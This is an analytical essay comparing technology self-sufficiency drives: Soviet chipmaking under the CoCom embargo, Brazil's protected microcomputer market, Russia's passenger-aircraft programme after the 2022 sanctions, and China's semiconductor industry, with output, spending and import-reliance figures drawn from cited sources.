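In this invented example, 97% of the second factory's chips survive each step, so its yield is only about 5%. It is just two percentage points worse than the first factory at each step, but it gets about an eighth as many working chips from the same silicon.

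Chipmakers achieve higher yields with practice. Major American manufacturers credited much of their success to very large output, which let them quickly find the steps that spoiled the most chips. Western and Japanese companies shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Soviet engineers therefore had far fewer failures to learn from. They often spread a processor's work over several simple chips, which were easier to make but bulkier and less reliable than a single complex one.

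Materials were another obstacle. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, which stores data in magnetically coated wires. The factory came with extensive documentation and could make 120 million bits of memory a year. In its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5% of its capacity, because Soviet base metals were too low in quality. The Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory in 1976.

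The Soviet Union was also short of experienced people. Many of the universities training programmers had no computer. Asia Times attributes part of the later decline in Soviet microelectronics to anti-Jewish purges that removed many creative staff from Zelenograd, the industry's main centre. Chinese chipmakers face some of the same obstacles today, though they have much more money and a far larger market.

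### What the embargo stopped

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. The Insider reports that its list covered computers, microelectronics and other goods with civilian and military uses. CoCom eventually had 17 members and lasted until 1994.

CoCom mostly stopped the sale of the newest computers and of whole factories. By 1973 the Soviet Union had tried and failed to buy a complete chip plant. The US government also refused to let an American firm sell the Soviets two plants, worth nearly $50 million, for making magnetic tape and disk packs.

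Western governments also approved the export of several System/360 computers to Eastern Europe, where Soviet engineers could inspect them. The Soviet Union bought several dozen machines for etching circuit boards, mostly from the United States, and reportedly two circuit-board plants from France. Between 1972 and 1977, Western companies sold it at least $150 million worth of computers for work such as booking flights and searching for oil.

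The Soviet Union also obtained Western technology through theft and smuggling. A National Academies panel that reviewed American intelligence called the Soviet effort massive, well financed and frequently effective. By the mid-1980s, US officials had counted more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment in the Soviet Union, some of it not subject to export controls. They credited this equipment with cutting the Soviet lag in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years. These officials wanted tighter controls, so they had a reason to stress how much the equipment had helped.

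The embargo probably slowed Soviet chipmaking, but it was not the only obstacle. The Yerevan factory arrived complete and still produced very little. Inspecting an IBM computer helped engineers build a prototype, but the CIA judged that it did not shorten the step from the laboratory to mass production. Levin acknowledges in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that by the time ES computers could serve many users at screens, in the mid-1980s, personal computers were replacing them.

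### Brazil's reserved market

In 1977 Brazil's military government began reserving the market for small computers for Brazilian-owned firms, even though the country was free to buy foreign ones. Several countries protected their computer makers, but Luzio (1994), in *The Brazilian Microcomputer Industry*, singles out Brazil for its broad policy and strong opposition to foreign participation. IBM and Burroughs could still make large mainframes in Brazil, but foreign companies could not make microcomputers there.

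Tigre and Botelho (1999), in *Brazil Meets the Global Challenge*, describe Brazil's market reserve as a greenhouse. In return for protection, firms had to develop their own technology and use domestic parts, and they could not buy designs abroad when Brazilian ones were available. A 1984 law extended the reserve for eight years.

Brazilian firms made all legal microcomputer sales, and ten of them made about 80%. But by one estimate, smugglers supplied 65% of all personal computers by 1991. If that is right, the self-sufficiency rate, meaning the share of computers made by Brazilian-owned firms, was about 35%. Large companies and government offices had to buy legal machines because they were easy targets for raids.

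*Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (Luzio and Greenstein, 1995) uses 2,461 advertised prices for 513 Brazilian models. It estimates how much each feature, such as memory or disk space, added to the price in order to compare similar machines in Brazil and the United States. A Brazilian computer cost 70 to 100% more than a similar American one. In 1985 Brazilian buyers got about as much for their money as Americans had in mid-1981. The Christian Science Monitor's *Foreign Firms Flood Market, Making Local Industry Reel* puts Brazilian prices at four to five times American ones, but the 1995 estimate is more reliable because it accounts for differences between machines.

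From 1984 to 1990, the price of Brazilian microcomputers of a given performance fell by about 17% a year, but American prices fell faster, so Brazil's lag grew to more than five years. Domestic parts such as transistors and picture tubes cost two to five times the world price, a problem similar to the one Brazil's truck makers had in the 1960s. The lag was still shorter than for Soviet mainframes, perhaps because Brazilian firms could import Intel's chips instead of making their own. Luzio and Greenstein estimate that protection cost buyers nearly 20% of what they spent on Brazilian microcomputers.

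### Why Brazil gave it up

By mid-1986 even sympathetic trade journalists were asking whether the reserve was enriching Brazilian owners without developing much Brazilian technology. Seward notes that the microcomputer industry consisted almost entirely of firms cloning IBM's personal computer. Exporters, including carmakers, complained that expensive electronics held back their factories, and the United States pressed for access to the market.

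Fernando Collor promised to end the policy during his presidential campaign and took office in 1990. Firms cut prices sharply and dropped their weakest models before the barriers came down. Dollar prices for a given level of performance then fell by nearly 50% a year, though exchange-rate changes may explain part of the drop. In October 1992 Brazil opened the market and lowered its computer tariffs to 35%.

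Brazil had more than 60 computer hardware firms in the early 1990s. Most closed, moved into services or sold themselves to foreign companies. Many engineers lost their jobs, and others ended up selling their foreign partners' machines.

Tigre and Botelho nevertheless think the policy had some lasting benefits. Brazil's skilled workers helped attract foreign computer factories, and three Brazilian manufacturers, Itautec, SID and Procomp, survived by automating banks. High inflation had pushed Brazilian banks to computerize early, and they had worked closely with local suppliers. In the late 1990s Itautec was still the country's second-largest computer company, behind IBM. Its bank systems met needs that foreign firms knew less well, whereas the makers of IBM clones had been competing with a product that improved every year.

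## Russia's passenger aircraft since the 2022 sanctions

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western sanctions cut its airlines off from new aircraft and spare parts, and Boeing and Airbus announced that they would stop servicing jets in Russia, according to Fortune (2022). The airlines could not reverse this, whereas Brazil had chosen to shut out foreign computers and could let them back in. In June 2022 the Russian government adopted a programme to build about a thousand aircraft at home by 2030. By November 2026 officials were preparing to end it early, and airlines still relied on hundreds of Airbuses and Boeings.

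### What the airlines flew in 2022

In April 2022, aircraft built in Russia or the former Soviet Union made up 32.9% of the fleet, according to Interfax's *Putin instructs to boost share of domestic aircraft in Russia* (2024). The other 67.1% were foreign jets, which accounted for about 95% of passenger traffic.

Even 32.9% overstates what Russia could build alone. The Superjet, a regional jet with about 100 seats, had engines from a joint venture with the French firm Safran. The larger MC-21, which was still in testing, had been designed around American Pratt & Whitney engines. Half of the aircraft industry's components and technologies were foreign in 2021, according to a government document seen by Reuters and described in Cyprus Mail (2022).

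The most urgent problem was maintenance. The transport ministry warned in a draft, reported in Interfax's *Russian aviation strategy to 2030 anticipates drop in traffic* (2022), that stocks of some parts would last only two to five months. Tyres and brake linings were a particular worry. A Russian manufacturer had a prototype main tyre for the Superjet in the laboratory but expected testing to take about a year.

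### Replacing engines, electronics and wings

Russia had to finish developing most of its substitutes after the cutoff, whereas Stalin's government had bought its foreign factories before it cut imports. Russia also had to prove that the substitutes were safe, because an airliner cannot carry passengers until the aviation authority, Rosaviatsiya in Russia, certifies the design. A new engine can change an aircraft's weight and balance and the systems connected to the engine, so engineers have to redesign parts of the aircraft and repeat many of the tests.

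Russian engineers developed the PD-8 engine for the Superjet. They tested it against ice, hail, birds and a broken fan blade, and ran it for more than 6,500 hours before Rosaviatsiya certified it in June 2026. Ferra.ru's *Российский двигатель ПД-8 для SJ-100 официально признали годным к полётам* (2026) reports that development took about six years instead of the usual twelve. Work had therefore begun around 2020, before the cutoff, yet the engine was not certified until four years after it. Rostec, the state conglomerate that owns the main aircraft makers, finished certifying the Superjet's Russian avionics (onboard electronics) only in December 2026, according to AEX.RU's *Ростех сертифицировал авионику для импортозамещенного SJ-100* (2026).

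The MC-21 needed a Russian engine, the PD-14, as well as new avionics and a Russian composite material for its wings. RFE/RL reports that the changes added 6 tonnes and cut the aircraft's range by a quarter, from 5,100 to 3,830 kilometres. Steve Trimble of Aviation Week, who had once called the MC-21 the world's most underrated aircraft programme, told RFE/RL that the Russian replacements were far inferior. Roman Gusarov, who edits a Russian aviation website, defends the range in Zubov (2026), *Авиапром и рынок* ("The aircraft industry and the market"), an interview for the newspaper Trud. He says that about 3,900 kilometres covers 90% of routes within Russia and that the Boeing 737 also started with a short range. His argument is reasonable for an aircraft that will fly mostly at home, but foreign airlines that can buy an Airbus have little reason to accept the shorter range.

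One late component can delay the whole aircraft, because many systems are certified together with the aircraft. In April 2026 the industry minister, Anton Alikhanov, said the developers of some MC-21 systems were a year behind schedule, according to Interfax's *Russian ministry hopes for MC-21 airliner certification in Oct* (2026).

The test counts suggest that this is still a serious problem. In March 2026 the MC-21 had completed about 30% of its certification flights, and Rosaviatsiya's head, Dmitry Yadrov, expected about 200 more by the end of the year. By 8 October it had completed 115 of 301, according to Kommersant's *Sukhoi Superjet-100 завершил почти 80% летных испытаний* (2026). That is about 25 more flights in roughly seven months. To meet the certification date of mid-2027 that Yadrov gave in September, crews would need to complete more than 20 a month. Over a similar period the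 Superjet went from 77 or 78% of its flight programme to 79%, so either testing had almost stopped or the list of tests had grown.

### Promised and delivered

The June 2022 programme had more than 770 billion roubles in funding, according to Aviacionline's *Sanctions* (2022). By January 2024 the government had ordered that 865.6 billion roubles (about 10 billion dollars at the October 2026 exchange rate) go to civil aircraft by 2030, according to www1.ru's *От SJ-100 до «Байкалов» и «Ладоги»* (2024). The two sums probably overlap, and neither measures what the government has spent.

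Planners wanted 1,036 aircraft by 2030, including 270 MC-21s, 142 new Superjets, 70 Il-114 turboprops and 70 Tu-214s, medium-range jets of Soviet origin. Russia had produced 32 civil aircraft in 2021, so output had to grow almost sixfold. The analyst Richard Aboulafia called the target "basically impossible" at the time and noted that Russia and the rest of the Soviet Union had built only about 2,000 large jetliners in their history.

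| Period | Planned | New aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, before the sanctions | n/a | 52, of which 30 were Airbuses and Boeings |
| 2022 to 2024 | 108 | 7 to 12 Superjets, with imported parts |
| 2025 | 15 (revised target) | 1 Tu-214, for a ministry |
| 2026, to 20 November | over 20 Superjets (2024 revision) | none to airlines under the programme |

The planned 108 aircraft and the lower count of Superjets are BBC figures, reported in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia revealed to have built just 7 of the 108 passenger planes* (2024). The higher count and the 2021 figures come from Stolyarov and Marrow's *Russia's struggle to build commercial jets reflects deeper industrial malaise* (2025). The BBC counted aircraft built since the invasion, while Stolyarov and Marrow counted additions to the fleet, which may include some jets finished before the invasion. Either way, these Superjets were built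 from stockpiled foreign parts, which is presumably why Trud could write in November 2026 that airlines had received none of the thousand aircraft.

A few other deliveries may be under way. The first three Il-114s were due to reach a Russian customer within months, one of them by the end of 2026, according to AEX.RU's *Первые три Ил-114-300 будут переданы российскому заказчику в ближайшие месяцы* (2026). The United Aircraft Corporation, Rostec's aircraft subsidiary, told a state news agency that it had begun delivering updated Tu-214s, but Air Data News notes that the company did not say how many or to whom.

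The MC-21's delivery dates have slipped repeatedly. The 2022 plan was for six aircraft in 2024. In May 2024 the Cabinet changed this to nine in 2025, according to www1.ru's *The Cabinet clarified the delivery dates for the MC-21* (2024). In January 2025 Rostec moved the start of serial production to 2026, according to Air Data News' *Serial production of Russian jetliner MC-21 postponed to 2026*. Aeroflot, Russia's largest airline, now expects its first MC-21s between September and December 2027, according to AEX.RU's *Первые поставки новых отечественных самолетов МС-21 "Аэрофлоту" ожидаются в сентябре* (2026).

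In June 2022, the first MC-21 delivery was expected within two and a half years. In October 2026, it was still expected to be about a year away, so the wait had shrunk by about a year and a half in more than four years. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the first delivery will come in about 2029. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because Gusarov has seen four finished aircraft at the Irkutsk factory and many fuselages for later ones.

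Officials often blame high interest rates, which probably contribute because they make aircraft more expensive to build and buy. But airlines could not have flown the uncertified MC-21 even with cheap credit. Lack of certification is also only part of the explanation, since the Tu-214 is behind schedule even though it and its sister model, the Tu-204, have been in production for thirty years. The Kazan factory was supposed to deliver three Tu-214s in 2023, seven in 2024 and ten in 2025. It has built one since the invasion, and work on that one began in 2019, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Gusarov says two factories together averaged three of these jets a year and built them largely by hand. Mechanics could not always move a component from one Tu-204 to another because the mounting points did not line up. Russia.Post attributes the programme's failure partly to an acute shortage of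 skilled workers, machines and equipment, and the army has since been recruiting from the same workforce. One person in the industry told the BBC that the plan was an "imitation of activity" meant to reassure the government.

Officials are now drafting a production schedule to 2035 with 264 MC-21s, 182 Superjets, 166 Tu-214s, 93 Il-114s and 23 wide-body Il-96s. Airlines may not want all of them. The current Tu-214 needs three people in the cockpit, one more than a modern jet. The airline S7 would like 100 Tu-214s with four crews for each, so it would need 400 more pilots than with a two-person cockpit. At Gusarov's figure of 500,000 roubles a month each, the extra pilots would cost 2.4 billion roubles a year. S7 is waiting for a two-pilot version.

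### How the airlines kept flying

Russian airlines were already stripping some jets for parts by August 2022. If ten jets are grounded because each lacks a different part, mechanics can strip one to repair the other nine. Stripping one doesn't help if all ten lack the same part. The method therefore works well for parts that fail at random and badly for tyres and brakes, which wear out on every jet.

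Airlines also bought parts through intermediaries. Reuters saw customs records showing that at least $300,000 worth of parts arrived in 2024 through Turkey, China, Kyrgyzstan and the United Arab Emirates, including some made by Safran, Honeywell and Rolls-Royce. It found no evidence that these companies had broken sanctions. The sum is tiny for a fleet of more than 700 aircraft, so the records probably cover only a small part of the trade. Alexander Lanetsky, an aviation consultant, told Novaya Gazeta Europe that smuggled parts and black-market software were not completely reliable or safe.

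Restoring retired aircraft added almost as many to Russia's fleet as building new ones did. Rostec selected twelve retired Russian-made airliners for restoration, and ten were flying again by January 2026, according to BB.LV's *Only a third of Russian civil aircraft are produced in the country* (2026). The airline Rossiya was also restoring Boeing 747s it had stored during the pandemic.

These measures could not fully replace normal maintenance. In June 2026, the largest airlines, which carry over 90% of passengers, were not using 130 of their 673 aircraft, according to a Kommersant count reported by Lenta.ru (2026). The main reason was prolonged maintenance. The usual idle share is at most 10%, according to BFM.ru's *У российских перевозчиков простаивает 20% от парка самолетов* (2026), so about 63 more aircraft than normal were out of use, nearly five times the 13 new aircraft that Stolyarov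 and Marrow counted. Experts told BFM.ru this was still a fairly good result under sanctions.

Airlines have made up for some of the lost capacity by filling their planes. In the summer peak of 2024 they sold over 96% of seats, which left almost no room for growth. Ticket prices rose steadily in 2023 and 2024, and the government asked Central Asian airlines to fly routes inside Russia. According to Vedomosti (2026), foreign airlines, which can still add aircraft, had taken half of Russia's international market by December 2026.

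The effect on safety is less clear. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported 30% more incidents involving passenger planes in 2024 than in 2023, but a single year's increase could be partly due to chance, and the figure does not show how many incidents were caused by missing parts. In July 2025 an Antonov An-24 crashed in Russia's far east, killing all 48 people on board. A shortage of Western parts is an unlikely cause because the plane was a Soviet model built in 1976, though a lack of new regional aircraft helps keep such old ones in use. *Russia Is Betting on the MC-21 to Reverse Its Aviation Decline* (Roslyakov, 2026) cites people in the industry who said that Russia had so far avoided a safety crisis but that its fleet would keep shrinking.

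### Living off the stock

In its main forecast of April 2022, the transport ministry expected Russia to have 427 foreign and 572 domestic aircraft in 2025. In October 2025 major airlines had 1,088 aircraft in service, and 67% of their fleet was foreign, which implies about 730 foreign and 360 domestic aircraft. The ministry's totals probably also include cargo, private and government aircraft, so the domestic figures are hard to compare. But the ministry clearly underestimated how many foreign jets would stay in service, and it expected growth in domestic production that did not happen.

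Airlines can keep existing jets flying with mechanics, parts and some ingenuity, fixing one fault at a time, but building a replacement takes a whole industry, and all of the essential parts have to be ready together. A country can therefore maintain its existing jets well for years without getting much closer to replacing them. The same could be true of AI hardware.

The stock still runs down. If a share $w$ of a fleet of $N$ aircraft leaves service each year, the number of deliveries $D$ needed to keep the fleet the same size is

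$$D = wN$$

Gusarov estimates that a fleet normally loses 2 to 3% of its aircraft a year, so Russia would need 22 to 33 replacements annually to maintain its fleet of 1,088. It has been adding about four a year. Even with no deliveries, a fleet shrinking by 2.5% a year would take 27 years to halve, so the shortage can stay bearable for a long time.

The losses may soon speed up. Yadrov has said that 339 aircraft, 230 of them Russian-made, could leave the fleet by 2030. That averages about 68 a year over five years, a pace that would halve the fleet in about eight years. Rostec hopes to build 68 aircraft in 2030 (36 MC-21s, 20 Superjets and 12 Il-114s), according to a May 2026 report by Air Data News, so it would have to meet its full target just to offset the average annual loss.

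The government has lowered its expectations for the share of domestic aircraft in airline fleets. Its 2022 programme, as amended in 2023, set a target of 81.8% by 2030, but in May 2024 President Vladimir Putin reduced this to at least 50%. The state programme's forecast for 2029 is now 37%, according to Prime's *Российские самолеты в 2029 году будут составлять 37% флота авиакомпаний* (2026). That is about four percentage points above the share in April 2022.

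## China's chip production, spending and reliance on imports since 2014

Russia drew up its aircraft programme after losing its suppliers, but China set up a national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the United States restricted sales to China's whole chip industry. China kept buying foreign chips and machines in the meantime. By 2026, one Chinese company was earning a tenth of the world's revenue from DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, and Chinese designs made up about half of the AI chips going into the country's data centres. But China had missed its goal of 70% self-sufficiency in chips by a wide margin, and its most advanced phone processor of 2025 performed like a foreign one from three years earlier.

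### Goals and restrictions

The 2014 fund, usually called the Big Fund, invests state and private money in chip companies. In 2015 the government followed it with Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan for advanced industries that included the 70% goal.

The United States imposed its restrictions later and in steps, according to *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026). In 2019 the US government put Huawei, which makes phones and telecoms equipment, on a trade blacklist. Late in 2020 Huawei lost access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its best chips. In 2022 the United States extended its controls to the whole Chinese chip industry to limit China's ability to design and make advanced chips.

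In early 2026, 13 Chinese executives proposed a new goal of 80% self-sufficiency by 2030, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026). They also want stable production of 14-nanometre chips and a test line that makes 7-nanometre chips entirely on Chinese machines. (Smaller numbers indicate newer generations of manufacturing process, but the numbers no longer describe the size of any part.) The government's plan for 2026 to 2030 makes chips a priority. But the 80% figure comes from executives at companies such as SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, and the memory maker YMTC, according to Chinascope's *China Targets Raising Semiconductor Self-Sufficiency to 80 Percent* (2026). Their companies would probably receive much of the resulting support.

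### Counting the money

The Big Fund's first round raised 138.7 billion yuan, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. The second, in 2019, raised 204 billion, according to All About Industries' *China is investing significantly more money in its chip industry*. The third, set up in May 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion, the South China Morning Post reports. The three rounds total 686.7 billion yuan, or about $103 billion at the November 2026 exchange rate.

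MERICS's *Semiconductors* describes this sum as money China has already invested, which is probably too strong because the third round has a fifteen-year term. Some of the capital also came from companies and banks, and the fund may earn some of it back.

The Big Fund is only part of the public support. Cities and provinces also run funds, and IGCC's *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy* credits them with nurturing several of the strongest companies, including the DRAM maker CXMT in Hefei and YMTC in Wuhan. Tax breaks and government purchases add more. RAND finds that several of these measurable kinds of support have levelled off or declined since about 2022, while mandates have shifted costs onto companies. For example, if officials tell an AI company to buy a slower domestic chip, the company bears a cost that does not appear in any public budget.

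Estimates of China's total chip spending since 2014 differ by about a factor of two. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's decade-long semiconductor push* cites a New York Times figure of $150 billion but suggests it is far too low. A US congressional analysis, reported in Opportimes' *Semiconductor industry* (2023), put the total at $322 billion by 2023. Nearly half of that is the $150 billion in state money that the Big Fund announced at the outset, which is more than its three rounds have raised together. A study by the Washington think tank CSIS found that China spent about 3.6 times as much as the United States on chip policy from 2014 to 2023. The study leaves out the Big Fund's third round and most of the recent American grants, according to index.vn's *China's semiconductor policy spending*.

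Public support for China's chip companies since 2014 has probably exceeded $150 billion, but nobody has a good total. ChinaTalk's *China's SME Industrial Policy* explains that researchers can compile lists of announced schemes, which show what kinds of help governments offer but not how much money reached chip companies. Bloomberg has since reported that the government was considering as much as $70 billion more in support.

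### Why the self-sufficiency rates disagree

According to Nikkei, Chinese companies supplied 33% of the chips China used in 2024. The rate is much lower when counted by factory location. TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025) expected fabs in China, including foreign-owned ones, to produce $33.6 billion worth of chips in 2025, equal to about 18% of the $183 billion Chinese market.

| Year | What counts as domestic | Rate | Source |
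|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Chips from any fab in China | 15.9% | IC Insights |
| 2020 | Chips from Chinese companies' fabs in China | 5.9% | IC Insights |
| 2020 | Chips from Chinese companies | 14% | BCG |
| 2024 | Chips from Chinese companies | 33% | Nikkei |
| 2025 (forecast) | Chips from any fab in China | 18% | TechInsights |

The figures from the research firm IC Insights appear in Evertiq's *China to fall far short of its ‘Made in China 2025’ goals*, and the 14% comes from Boston Consulting Group (BCG).

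If a Chinese company designs a chip, pays a fab in Taiwan $10 to make it and sells it for $25, a count by company includes $25 of domestic supply and a count by factory location includes none. If SMIC makes the chip instead, the count by location may include only SMIC's $10 fee, even though the chip adds $25 to the market. This difference in counting probably explains why BCG's rate for 2020 was more than twice IC Insights' rate for Chinese companies. BCG seems to have included firms that had their chips made abroad, as Huawei then did.

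Even Nikkei's figure of 33% may be too high. Companies headquartered in China have about 4.5% of the world chip market, according to the CSIS study. China bought 34% of the world's chips in 2020 and a somewhat smaller share since. If its share is now 30%, companies with 4.5% of world sales could meet at most 15% of its needs. Nikkei's figure may be higher because it covers a later year than the CSIS figure or counts more than sales of finished chips.

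China's chip production looks far better by volume. *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* (Wang, 2026) reports that Chinese factories made 484 billion chips in 2025, up from 109 billion in 2015. If these are the same chips that TechInsights valued at $33.6 billion, they were worth about 7 cents each on average. *中国半导体加速突围 全球份额升至27.4%* (中财网, 2026) puts the industry's total sales at 1,733 billion yuan, or 27.4% of the world market, which is more than seven times TechInsights' production value. The sales total probably combines the sales of designers, fabs and packaging firms, so the same chip may be counted two or three times.

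Exports are misleading too. China exported $202 billion of chips in 2025, six times what TechInsights expected all the fabs in China to produce, so most were probably foreign chips that China had packaged or re-exported. In November 2026 the state newspaper Global Times reported that chip exports had more than doubled to $341 billion in ten months, and took this as a sign of rapid technological progress (Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Rising memory prices must also account for some of that increase.

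China was nowhere near 70% in 2025 by any of the rates in the table. The share made in China rose from 10.2% in 2010 to about 18% in 2025. To reach 80% by 2030, Nikkei's rate would have to rise by nearly 8 percentage points a year from 2024. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) includes a forecast of 66% by 2035 for advanced chips alone.

### Mature chips and memory

China has done best with mature chips, which use older processes and go into products such as cars and washing machines. The industry body SEMI expects China's share of world capacity for these chips to rise from 25% in 2024 to 42% in 2028. SMIC, which makes both mature and advanced chips, had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 90.8% of it came from China. Its fabs were running at nearly full capacity. In *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency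 one*, Hsiao (2026) considers this a narrower success than the headlines suggest.

Growth in memory has been much faster. CXMT had less than 1% of world DRAM revenue in 2023, 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 10% a year later, according to Financial News (2026). Zhang (2026) reports in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* that CXMT's revenue was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than five times SMIC's revenue and about seven times CXMT's own revenue a year earlier.

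Much of the sevenfold increase in CXMT's revenue was luck, because the company's market share had risen only about two and a half times over a similar period. The rest came from growth in the whole market, where a shortage was pushing up prices. CXMT's chief executive also credits new capacity and better yields. If prices fall, revenue will fall too, but the company will still have its fabs and the experience it has gained.

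YMTC makes NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off. In the second quarter of 2026 it had 14% of world shipments, according to DriversCloud's *YMTC Secures a Spot on the Global Flash Memory Leaderboard*. Caixin's *YMTC Overtakes Kioxia by Shipments to Rank No. 3* (2026) ranks it third by volume but fifth by revenue. YMTC sells mainly for use in consumer products, while its rivals sell more to data centres.

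IGCC judges YMTC to be at the technological frontier, while CXMT is still behind. This may be partly because flash makers such as YMTC fit in more data by stacking layers (YMTC's current chips have 267), so they depend less on printing finer patterns. The DRAM that CXMT was supplying for Huawei phones in late 2025 was roughly a generation older than a type Samsung had produced in volume since 2022. CXMT announced mass production of its next generation in September 2026, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026).

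### Huawei's phone processors

The effects of losing a foreign supplier are clearest at Huawei, because it had been one of TSMC's largest customers. After losing TSMC in late 2020, Huawei used processors from the American company Qualcomm in its best phones, but export controls limited those processors to 4G. In August 2023, just under three years after the cutoff, it released a phone with a 7-nanometre flagship processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC.

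The Kirin 9030, which followed in late 2025, used SMIC's newest process, N+3. Engineers at the research firm SemiAnalysis cut one open and measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, a process several generations old (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*). TechInsights concluded in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) that N+3 was still well behind the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. Huawei had used TSMC's 5-nanometre process in 2020, so five years later it still had not regained that density.

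How far China trails the most advanced chips depends on the measure. Overall, Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro performed like Android flagships from three years earlier. Its fastest core did about as much per clock cycle as a 2021 design from Arm, and less than an Apple core from 2020. The gap in energy efficiency was wider. A low-power Apple core did 20% more work on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core did on 4.5 watts, which is more than five times as much work per unit of energy.

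SMIC achieved its density without EUV machines, which it cannot buy. For the finest patterns, it appears to have printed lines 128 nanometres apart and turned each one into four by repeated coating and etching. Every added step costs money and lowers the yield. SMIC does not publish its yields, but SemiAnalysis concluded that N+3 was less mature than N6 and more expensive to run.

The team thinks SMIC's next process could match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre one, though it would probably take longer to develop than N+3 did. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic, and its roadmap reaches 295 million transistors per square millimetre in 2031, counting all the layers. SemiAnalysis used the same method for an AMD chip due in 2026 and got 460 million.

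Some of the Kirin phones also had foreign memory. The 12-gigabyte version the team examined contained Samsung DRAM, and the 16-gigabyte ones contained DRAM from either Samsung or CXMT.

### AI chips

Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls, according to an interview with its chief executive, Jensen Huang, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it had 34% of the market for data-centre AI chips, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei, which makes the Ascend chips, had 28%, and four other Chinese designers had a combined 19%, bringing the domestic share to at least 47%. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) puts the domestic share above half.

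Huawei's increase in shipments made up for about half of Nvidia's decline in those six months. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, about 530,000 fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Most other Chinese makers also sold more.

These shares count chips, and one AI chip can do far more work than another. By value, China supplied only 6% of the world's AI chips in the first half of 2026 but accounted for 20 to 30% of demand, according to a Chinese think tank that Zhang cites. Even if China had exported none of its chips, they would have met only 20 to 30% of its own demand. The figures by number and by value come from different sources, but the gap between them suggests that the average Chinese chip is much cheaper than the average Nvidia chip, and probably less powerful. Nvidia also still leads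 in chips for training the most advanced models.

An Ascend chip can count as domestic and still depend on imports. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked DRAM chips that supply data very quickly. Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron dominate production. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume in November 2026. Huawei sells HBM as its own but has not named the manufacturer. *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동* (박, 2026) reports that people in the Korean industry doubt that China's CXMT can mass-produce even the older HBM3 within two or three years. In September 2026 the Russian technology site CNews reported that Chinese makers had raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50% because foreign suppliers were charging much more for memory.

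At the same September event, Huawei admitted that it could not meet demand and moved the training version of its next Ascend chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027 (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Even Global Times, which is usually enthusiastic, lists HBM, advanced packaging and manufacturing capacity as limits on output.

### What a complete local supply chain would cost

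In April 2021 BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, published *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*. It estimated that giving every major region its own complete supply chain, large enough to meet its 2019 demand, would have taken at least $1 trillion in extra investment and raised chip prices by 35 to 65%. The chains would also have cost up to $125 billion a year more to run, according to MUFG's *The staggering cost of semiconductor self-sufficiency* (2022). Buyers of Latin American trucks in the 1960s paid a premium similar to the estimated rise in chip prices.

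The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) had an interest in a high estimate of the cost of self-sufficiency. Its summary, *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), used the estimate to argue for government incentives to make chips in the United States, which would go largely to SIA members. Many members also sold a great deal to China and wanted to continue, and a high cost of self-sufficiency is an argument against cutting off trade.

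BCG's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) credits global trade with lowering chip prices by 25 to 40%. This seems to be the 2021 result restated rather than an independent estimate, because a price rise of 35 to 65% is equivalent to a saving of 26 to 39% measured from the higher price.

The trillion-dollar estimate covers all regions, not just China, and is out of date because demand has grown a great deal since 2019. It also rests on the assumption that enough investment can buy self-sufficiency, but the Big Fund has had money for twelve years and China still cannot make HBM in volume.

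### What the export controls changed

Huawei's phones are the best evidence that the controls slowed China. Without the controls, Huawei would presumably have moved to TSMC's newer processes, as Apple did. SMIC has also advanced slowly. It took more than two years to get from its second 7-nanometre process to its third, which TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) described as still "elusive" in June 2025. A few months earlier, TechInsights' *China's Chipmakers* (2025) had said the controls had stalled SMIC's progress. "Delayed" would have been more accurate, since products made with the third process were in shops by the end of that year.

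The controls also gave Chinese suppliers customers who would otherwise have bought foreign chips. Huang complains that they forced Nvidia to cede a $50 billion market to Huawei. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the sales figures at least partly support his claim. Huawei has also had to design its processors without the leading American design software, which has given Chinese software makers a demanding customer.

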